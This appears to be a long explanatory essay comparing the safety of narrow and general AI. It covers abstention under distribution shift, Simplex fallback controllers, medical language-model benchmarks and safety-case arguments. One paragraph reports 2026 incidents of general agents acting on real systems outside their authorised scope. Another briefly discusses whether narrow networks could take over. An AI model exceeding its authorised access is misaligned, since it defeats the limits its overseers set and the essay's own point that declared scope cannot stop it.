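Müller and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold. They used familiar images to estimate how the chance of error rose with the score, and accepted a new image only if its predicted chance of error was no higher than the original error rate. With one of the better scores, this restored the original accuracy in most cases, but it accepted only a small share of images and some failures remained, so they call the approach "only tentative". Six of the nine classifiers used training methods designed to cope with new conditions,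 but they were no more accurate on the accepted images than a classifier with ordinary training.

### More recent results

These experiments date from 2023, but studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same weakness. Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention on photographs with increasing digital corruption, and on a cancer-detection task with images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the corruption increased, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect abstention score would have achieved. They write that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs".

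*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 16 networks that classify satellite and aerial images. The researchers added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severity levels. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. On clear images, withholding the 10% of answers a network was least confident in made the remaining answers more accurate. As the images got worse, this gain shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident networks the remaining answers became less accurate than the full set.

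Recalibrating the networks' confidence on clear images did not help, because those images contain no information about how clouds affect the networks. The clouds were artificial, and real ones might be easier or harder to handle. The study suggests using changes in a network's internal representation, instead of its confidence, to decide when it should abstain, but doesn't test whether this works.

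Müller's results on Terra Incognita give some support to that suggestion, because scores of this kind did best there. But Gogulapati found that under stable conditions, a simple distance score was clearly worse than confidence at detecting errors. A developer who chose a score by testing it on familiar data might therefore reject the one that would work best after a shift.

Recognising that an image is unfamiliar is also a different skill from recognising that an answer is probably wrong. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested models for both skills on fetal ultrasound images. Models trained to recognise the type of scanner were better at spotting changes in image characteristics but worse at deciding when to abstain from identifying the body part shown. The researchers had expected the models that were best at spotting unfamiliar images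 to be best at abstaining too. A hospital that rejected a model's answers on all unfamiliar images would lose many correct answers and still accept some errors on familiar-looking images.

A better score can't remove the problem completely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the shift or the option to decline some cases. A tool that can abstain can therefore have a guarantee without those assumptions, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many cases the tool will still answer.

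### Limiting what the tool can do

Restricting a tool's effects avoids these difficulties because it works even if the tool is wrong on every input. An operator can let a tool advise but not act, allow only steps that people can reverse, or cap a dose or a speed. A warehouse robot limited to walking pace hits people less hard than a faster one would, even if its vision system fails to recognise them.

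The limit has to cover the harm that matters. A maximum dose on an insulin pump caps how much insulin it can deliver, but doesn't protect the patient from getting too little, which can also make them dangerously ill. Choosing a safe range takes medical knowledge about the patient, but not knowledge about the network. Advice-only use can also fail. The radiologists in Taib's experiment kept full control of the decision and still missed cancers they had found without the AI.

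Control engineers have a more flexible design, the Simplex architecture, which lets an untrusted controller act freely until it comes close to causing harm. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, engineers first proposed it as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, with no guarantee of safety
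- a simple safe controller that takes over in dangerous situations
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller can only roll the aircraft upright and pull up. A monitor keeps checking whether that manoeuvre would still clear the terrain ahead, and the backup takes control when the margin has almost run out. Auto GCAS was built to protect human pilots, but the same arrangement would work with a neural network flying the aircraft.

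R is the set of flight conditions from which the pull-up manoeuvre still clears the ground. The aircraft stays safe if the monitor always switches before the aircraft leaves R. Engineers can work out R from the terrain, the aircraft's speed and height, and how fast it can climb. The calculation doesn't use the main controller's competence region C, so the main controller could be a network that fails in ways nobody has imagined. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about the design in general, saying its purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller fully verifiable.

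The guarantee is only as reliable as the information behind R. If the terrain map is wrong or the altimeter fails, the monitor may switch too late.

A safe fallback action, R, must also exist. An aircraft with enough height and speed can nearly always climb, and a car can usually stop, although not safely on a railway crossing. The missile-warning classifier has no such fallback, because ignoring its alarm is disastrous if the attack is real, and the commanders can't tell whether it is.

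A hospital using an X-ray tool has a safe fallback, which is for a radiologist to read the image, but it has no monitor to detect when the fallback is needed. Auto GCAS can measure height with an instrument much simpler than the flight controller, but a monitor that could detect a missed collapsed lung would have to find collapsed lungs, which is the job of the tool it is supposed to check. Fallback controllers therefore suit machines whose dangers can be detected from simple measurements, such as height, distance, speed or temperature, and are of little use for diagnosis.

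Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that a backup controller doesn't need to be proven safe in advance if the system checks its commands during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### What caution costs

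A fallback controller is usually less capable than the one it replaces. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch, so a single alarm ends the benefit of the better controller. The paper proposes a version that returns control to the better controller, a neural network, when it is safe and retrains it to make further switches less likely. The researchers tested this version on a small rover and an artificial pancreas, a device that controls a diabetic patient's insulin.

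When a tool abstains, it passes work to people who are often already busy. If a radiologist needs two minutes per image, the 3,000 referrals in the earlier example take 100 hours. The referred images are also likely to be harder than average, since the tool was least confident about them.

The British study of Google's mammography AI shows that replacing human work in one task can add work in another. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the AI, ordinary screening reads fell by 46.4%, but reads by the panels that settle disagreements rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by about a third. However, some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not panel reads, so the extra work would fall on a smaller group of specialists.

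These drawbacks give managers a reason to relax the restriction. In the worked example, removing the threshold would eliminate 3,000 readings and add 330 errors. Staff would notice the lighter workload in the first week, but some of the errors might not be discovered for years. The change would require no new software and perhaps no new label. A period without accidents under the restriction makes relaxing it look safer than it is, because success on the most confident 70% of cases is weak evidence about the other 30%. Companies may also resist restrictions that others request, as Waymo did when Austin's school district wanted the company's cars off the roads during school hours.

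Some operators commit from the start to a minimum level of use, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call an "automation floor" in *Certify or Refuse*. The system must answer at least a given share of cases while keeping errors among its answers below a given limit. Without the floor, it could meet any error limit by declining almost every case. After a shift in the data, meeting both requirements may be impossible.

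Liu and colleagues study covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. They simulated 1,024 situations and counted those in which a statistical procedure could certify both promises at once. When the procedure was given exact information about the change, it certified both in 583 situations. When it had to estimate the change from data, as a real operator would, it certified both in only eight. None of these certificates was wrong.

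They then tried the procedure on a real shift in data, moving a question-answering system from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. The procedure did not certify the system. An operator with a contract to automate a fixed share of the news questions would have had to break the contract or run the system without the guarantee.

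## Whether general AI is better or worse placed

Even if we cannot tell where a narrow tool fails, it may still be safer than general AI if general AI has the same problem or a worse one. The evidence about KataGo, X-ray tools and driverless cars covers only narrow tools, so it does not show which is safer.

An AI system can have a hidden weakness, which is a part of its job that people wrongly believe it does well, as with the X-ray tool and bedside images. Hidden weaknesses cause accidents when people rely on the system. A system can also have a hidden ability, which is something it can do outside its job without people knowing. Hidden abilities become dangerous when a user, or the system acting on its own, does damage with them.

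The X-ray tool's hidden abilities, such as reading the images of excluded 17-year-olds well, are harmless. A general system that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into other banks' computers, and not knowing about that ability is more serious.

### Early language models and easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for hidden weaknesses in 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. They answered five types of question:

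- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the most populous city within a given distance of another city
- multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- rearranging information, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order

The researchers asked people how hard the questions looked and gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. They wanted to know whether any model had a safe range, meaning a difficulty below which it made no errors or only errors that people would catch.

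The models did better on easier questions, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, but the models still got some of the easiest ones wrong. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, after correcting for guessing on the science questions.

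The later models also declined fewer questions. Early models often produced text that wasn't an answer, which nobody would rely on, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers. The later models also didn't reliably decline more often as the questions got harder, as abstention requires. In a second survey, people, most of them not experts, judged whether the models' answers were correct. They caught enough of the errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

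These results describe older systems. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and current systems use both. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, reports the same problems in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are also old. The study still shows that, despite their broad training, users could not recognise where these systems were competent. The premise that we cannot tell where a system works was true of these general systems, as it was of KataGo.

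### Newer models answering radiology questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models that organisations can run on their own computers. Each model answered 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. The researchers also repeated each question and measured a model's confidence by how consistently it chose the same option.

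They tested every model under six conditions, which differed in the text that came with the question.

| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The question alone** | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| **As much retrieved text as it could take** | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| **Results of a single search** | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| **A report from a multi-step search** | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
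| **A clinician's note with a distracting sentence** | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| **A clinician's note supporting the right answer** | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the single search, but also more dangerous ones. A hospital choosing between them on accuracy would have picked the riskier system. The difference in high-risk errors is only between one and two questions per model, however, and all 34 models received the same search results, so their results are not 34 independent tests of the search method.

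The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much larger. Clinicians wrote the notes already knowing the answers, so no hospital could expect 94.1% in practice. But the comparison shows that a model's error rate depends strongly on the text it receives. The six conditions accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model's family for 8%. This makes it hard to write an operating envelope for a general model. A measured failure rate applies to the model together with its search software, documents and instructions, and a hospital can change any of these in an afternoon. An X-ray tool that accepts only an image has fewer parts to change.

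The models' confidence was a poor warning of high-risk errors. When they answered without extra text, it averaged 87.8% on those errors and 94.9% on correct answers.

The same model can also do well on one run of a test and fail on the next. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* covers twelve models that each attempted an assessment task three times. Several made no errors on one run and failed on another. A conventional test with a single run could have ranked them among the best. By contrast, an ordinary image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so its maker learns nothing new by repeating the test.

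### How broad training could help

Defenders of general AI can reasonably argue that broader training reduces hidden weaknesses. A network that learned only from chest X-rays can score well at identifying collapsed lungs by detecting the chest drains used to treat them. A network that also learned from textbooks and millions of other images has had more chances to learn what a drain is, and that a lung can collapse in a patient who doesn't have one. It should therefore lose less accuracy when the mix of patients changes.

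A general model may also detect that something is wrong with its input. Given a photograph of a dog, a simple X-ray classifier will report either a collapsed lung or no collapsed lung, because it has no other outputs. A general model can reply that the picture shows a dog, or ask which patient the image belongs to.

This is an advantage for obvious mistakes, though makers can add simple checks to a narrow tool, as SmartChest's maker did for side views. Narrow systems can also ask questions, as the Waymo car in Austin did. The bigger difficulty is that images in a failure region look ordinary. A model needs some sign that it may be wrong before it can ask for help with one, and the models Wind and colleagues tested were nearly as confident in their dangerous errors as in their correct answers.

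Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, compared Google's Gemini with three narrow networks at outlining structures in medical images. For each narrow network, they selected the 5% of test images on which it had done best and the 5% on which it had done worst, then ran Gemini on the same images. The scores measure overlap with an expert's outline, where 100% is a perfect match.

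| Structure | Easy images: narrow network | Easy images: Gemini | Hard images: narrow network | Hard images: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowel polyps** | 97.4% | 87.7% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| **Breast tumours** | 95.2% | 70.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% |
| **Blood vessels in the retina** | 91.5% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 28.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini is more robust on the hard polyp and tumour images. But they chose those images because the narrow networks had failed on them. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good students who each fail five questions out of 100, mostly different ones. Ben will probably do well on the five that Anna failed, but this doesn't show that he copes better with hard questions. A fair test would also include the images on which Gemini did worst. The result for blood vessels is more convincing, because the narrow network did better than Gemini even on images chosen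 because the narrow network had failed on them.

An overlap of 20% is also too poor to guide a surgeon. But the experiment suggests that Gemini and the narrow networks fail on partly different images, so a large disagreement between them could be a useful reason to call a doctor.

### Matched pairs and unfamiliar images

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, avoided this selection problem by comparing general models with medical versions from the same family, usually of similar size. They used 12 datasets to test 18 models that process both images and text.

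Without further training, the medical versions were about 7 percentage points better at answering questions about medical images but had no clear advantage in diagnosis. The researchers then lightly trained both kinds of model on each dataset. On types of image that were rare or missing in the medical versions' original training, the general models then scored about 5 points higher in diagnosis (95% confidence interval −1 to 11) and 6 points higher in answering questions (0 to 11). Broad training may therefore help with unfamiliar images, but the measured benefit is small and could be close to zero.

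The light training raised the general models' average score for diagnosis on one collection of chest X-rays from 50.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 84.5%. The researchers left the original network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it. The resulting system does one bounded task, so it is a narrow tool even though most of its training was general.

How broadly an AI system is trained and how broadly it is used are separate choices. A hospital could take a broadly trained network, add a classifier for collapsed lungs and let it output only a yes or a no. The hospital might then get some of the robustness of broad training without letting a general system write messages or run programs. If so, better performance on unfamiliar data is a reason to train tools broadly, but only a weak reason to deploy general AI.

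### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Many of the "specialist" tools in these comparisons aren't narrow. OpenEvidence, a popular AI service for doctors, answers questions about every branch of medicine, so it is much closer to a general chatbot than to a tool that only reads X-rays. Two groups have compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general models did better than specialised clinical assistants. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the version published in June 2026, which compared the clinical assistants OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. AI models graded the answers to 500 questions from two public test sets, and physicians graded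 the answers to 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. The general models may have seen the public questions and answers during training. One reviewer, quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File*, thought the main observation might be right but that the study had "fundamental flaws". OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stand by their results and say they followed the journal's disclosure rules.

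*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points.

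This study also has a conflict of interest. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, so the test matched what its tool is normally asked. On questions from a public test set, OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy fell to 14.1 points. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

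Other tests of medical models give mixed results. *BRIDGE* (2025), which uses real clinical text, reports that most medical models do worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers built them on outdated base models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar pattern but notes that the models also differ in age, size and overall ability, so the scores can't show whether specialisation itself helps. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a small medical model, beat much larger general models on medical images. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on treatment plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

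These results fit how Adam Rodman, a doctor Spichak interviewed, uses these tools. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. But none of the comparisons measures how many patients would have been harmed if their doctors had followed the answers, so they are better evidence about which system doctors should consult than about which one fails more safely.

### Arguing that a system can't cause a catastrophe

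Hidden abilities undermine a different kind of safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use to show that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, strong controls may prevent it, or the system may be capable of causing harm but trustworthy enough not to. If AI becomes much more powerful, developers might eventually rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

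The argument from inability is the simplest, because it doesn't depend on a system's goals or on safeguards working. A developer has to:

1. list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe
2. identify an ability that each of them requires
3. show that the system lacks that ability, even when testers try hard to bring it out

For a chess program, the last step takes about a minute. The program can only output a move, so it can't send an email or design a virus. Drexler's point about missing information gives the same kind of assurance about his translation program. Engineers can reach these conclusions from each program's inputs and outputs, without knowing where it plays or translates badly.

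A general model that writes text and code has no such limit, so its developer has to rely on tests. Testers know the model can perform a dangerous task if it succeeds once, but they learn much less from a thousand failures, because different wording, a new tool or extra training might make it succeed. The 3/n rule doesn't help here, because it assumes randomly chosen uses, and a person who wants a dangerous result will keep changing the request.

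Zhou and colleagues found an innocent example of this in the early models they tested. Some could solve easy problems only when the researchers worded the request in a particular way. A tester who used other wordings would have concluded that those models lacked the ability.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described general agents acting on real systems outside their authorised scope, OpenAI in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic in a disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported in July. An authorised scope, like an operating envelope, is a declaration, and it can't stop a system that has the ability and access to go beyond it. Developers can still limit that access, but they then have to show that the limit holds, because they can no longer argue that the system is unable to do harm.

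Some defenders of narrow AI overstate what it can't do. Freezing a network's internal numbers before use, for example, offers little protection if the network can store text somewhere else. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay submitted for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, argues that narrow networks can't take over because developers freeze them, which leaves them unable to remember which steps of a plan they have completed. But developers usually freeze language models too, and agents built on those models keep track of their progress by writing notes and reading them back. The better reason for confidence in a chess program is that it can only output moves.

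### Narrow tools with harmful uses

The abilities a narrow AI tool lacks protect people only from harms that require those abilities. Scientists use specialised models to design proteins and drug molecules, and someone who wants to injure people can also use what such a model has learned about how molecules affect the body. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) raised this concern about their own field in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

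A design model of this kind may be too narrow to hold a conversation, make a plan or deceive anyone, and it may work exactly as its makers intended. The harm would come from its competence, so mapping where it fails would not prevent that harm. This case fits Mateusz's definition of a high-risk domain well, since the beneficial abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones.

The model produces only a design. Someone still has to make the substance, which takes materials, equipment and skill, and the design may not work. Controls on those later steps, and on who can use the model, limit its effects more reliably than confining it to one task does. A general model raises a further concern because it could help the same person with several of the steps, which a design model can't do.

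### When many users share a weakness

A single flaw can also affect many users at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each buy a different tool, and each tool has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. About ten hospitals will have a flawed tool, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a million. If they all use the same tool, the expected number of hospitals with the flaw is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 have it.

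Narrow tools can fail together in this way, as when Waymo's August software release affected 3,067 cars. But a flaw in a driving program affects only driving, while a flaw in a popular general model could affect hospitals, law firms and banks in the same week.

Buying models from different developers helps less than one might expect, because the models can make the same mistakes. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and found that, without extra text, all three chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. The 34 models tested erred on an average of 26.5% of questions. If three models each erred at that rate and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 1.9%. All 34 models were wrong on one question. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also reports that models from different families made identical errors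 on the hardest questions. Overlapping training data is one possible reason.

For the same reason, one general model may be a poor check on another. Feng and colleagues asked three general models to judge the same pairs of answers the physicians had judged. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its overall rankings tended to conflict with the physicians'.

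Shared use does allow a flaw to be found after fewer failures in total. If staff recognise 10% of failures and 1,000 hospitals pool their reports, a shared flaw causes an average of ten failures across all the hospitals by the time anyone recognises one. If every hospital had a different flaw, there would be an average of ten failures at each. The developer can also repair a shared tool everywhere at once. These advantages help when failures arrive gradually, but not when one strikes every hospital on the same morning.

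### Accidents and catastrophes

Whether narrow or general AI is safer depends on which part of the risk matters most. The comparison has to include how often each fails, how likely people are to notice, how much harm results, and how many users the same failure affects at once.

| | Narrow tool | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency of failure** | Often lower on familiar cases | Possibly lower on unfamiliar cases, but sensitive to its instructions and documents |
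| **Chance of detection** | Higher when errors take few forms and someone records outcomes | Can question odd inputs, but also gives plausible wrong answers |
| **Severity** | Depends on what the output controls, and usually easier to limit | Depends on the same thing, but text, code and actions are harder to limit |
| **Shared failures** | One product and one kind of task | Many kinds of task at once |

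For ordinary accidents, neither type is safer in general. A hospital should prefer the system whose uncaught failures do less harm to its own patients, and that could be the general one. Narrow tools are easier to test, however. Showing that a tool with one task fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 random cases without a failure. A general assistant with 50 different tasks would need 299 for each, or 14,950 in total, and staff would soon use it for tasks that had not been tested.

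The risk of catastrophe depends much more on how severe errors are. Suppose a narrow tool errs in 2% of uses and each error does one unit of harm, such as a delayed reading. Its expected harm is 0.02 units per use. A general agent errs in only 1% of uses, usually with the same one unit of harm, but once in ten million uses it does a million units. Its expected harm is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 units per use, more than five times as high. Most tests would still favour the agent, because they would be too small to catch such a rare disaster. It would take about 30 million uses without a disaster to show that disasters are that rare.

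If the hospital limits the agent to one unit of harm, the agent becomes the better choice. A narrow tool also has no advantage if its single output can start a war. So the case for narrow tools is strongest when the tool has a low effect bound and the general agent has broad access. This is common, since people usually deploy general agents to do many things.

### Joining narrow tools together

The essay on narrow AI also predicts that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform a single AGI. If an organisation connects those networks, it may end up with something close to a general system, as Drexler warned.

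Errors add up when tools work in a chain. If ten tools each err 1% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain fails in 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of uses. The true figure could be higher, because tools in a chain receive inputs from other programs, and these may differ from the inputs they were tested on. For example, a tool that summarises radiologists' reports may do well in tests and then fail on reports written by an X-ray tool.

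Connecting tools can also create abilities that none of them has alone. For example, one program might design molecules, another order chemicals and a third control laboratory equipment. Each has a sound inability argument because it can't both invent a substance and produce it, but the three together can. Ten tools can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and testing each tool separately doesn't test any of those combinations.

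Using several narrow tools also requires deciding which one handles each request. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes a design in which a large general model interprets the user's request and sends it to small specialised ones. This may work well, but the general model has its own hidden weaknesses, and a request sent to the wrong specialist falls outside the range that tool can handle reliably.

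A system of separate tools still has one safety advantage over a single general model: engineers can see the connections between the tools and limit them. They can require a person's approval between the design program and the chemical order, or prevent the ordering program from buying anything outside a fixed list. Nobody yet knows where to put a corresponding barrier inside a single network. The advantage is lost if the barriers are removed, and each barrier slows the work down.
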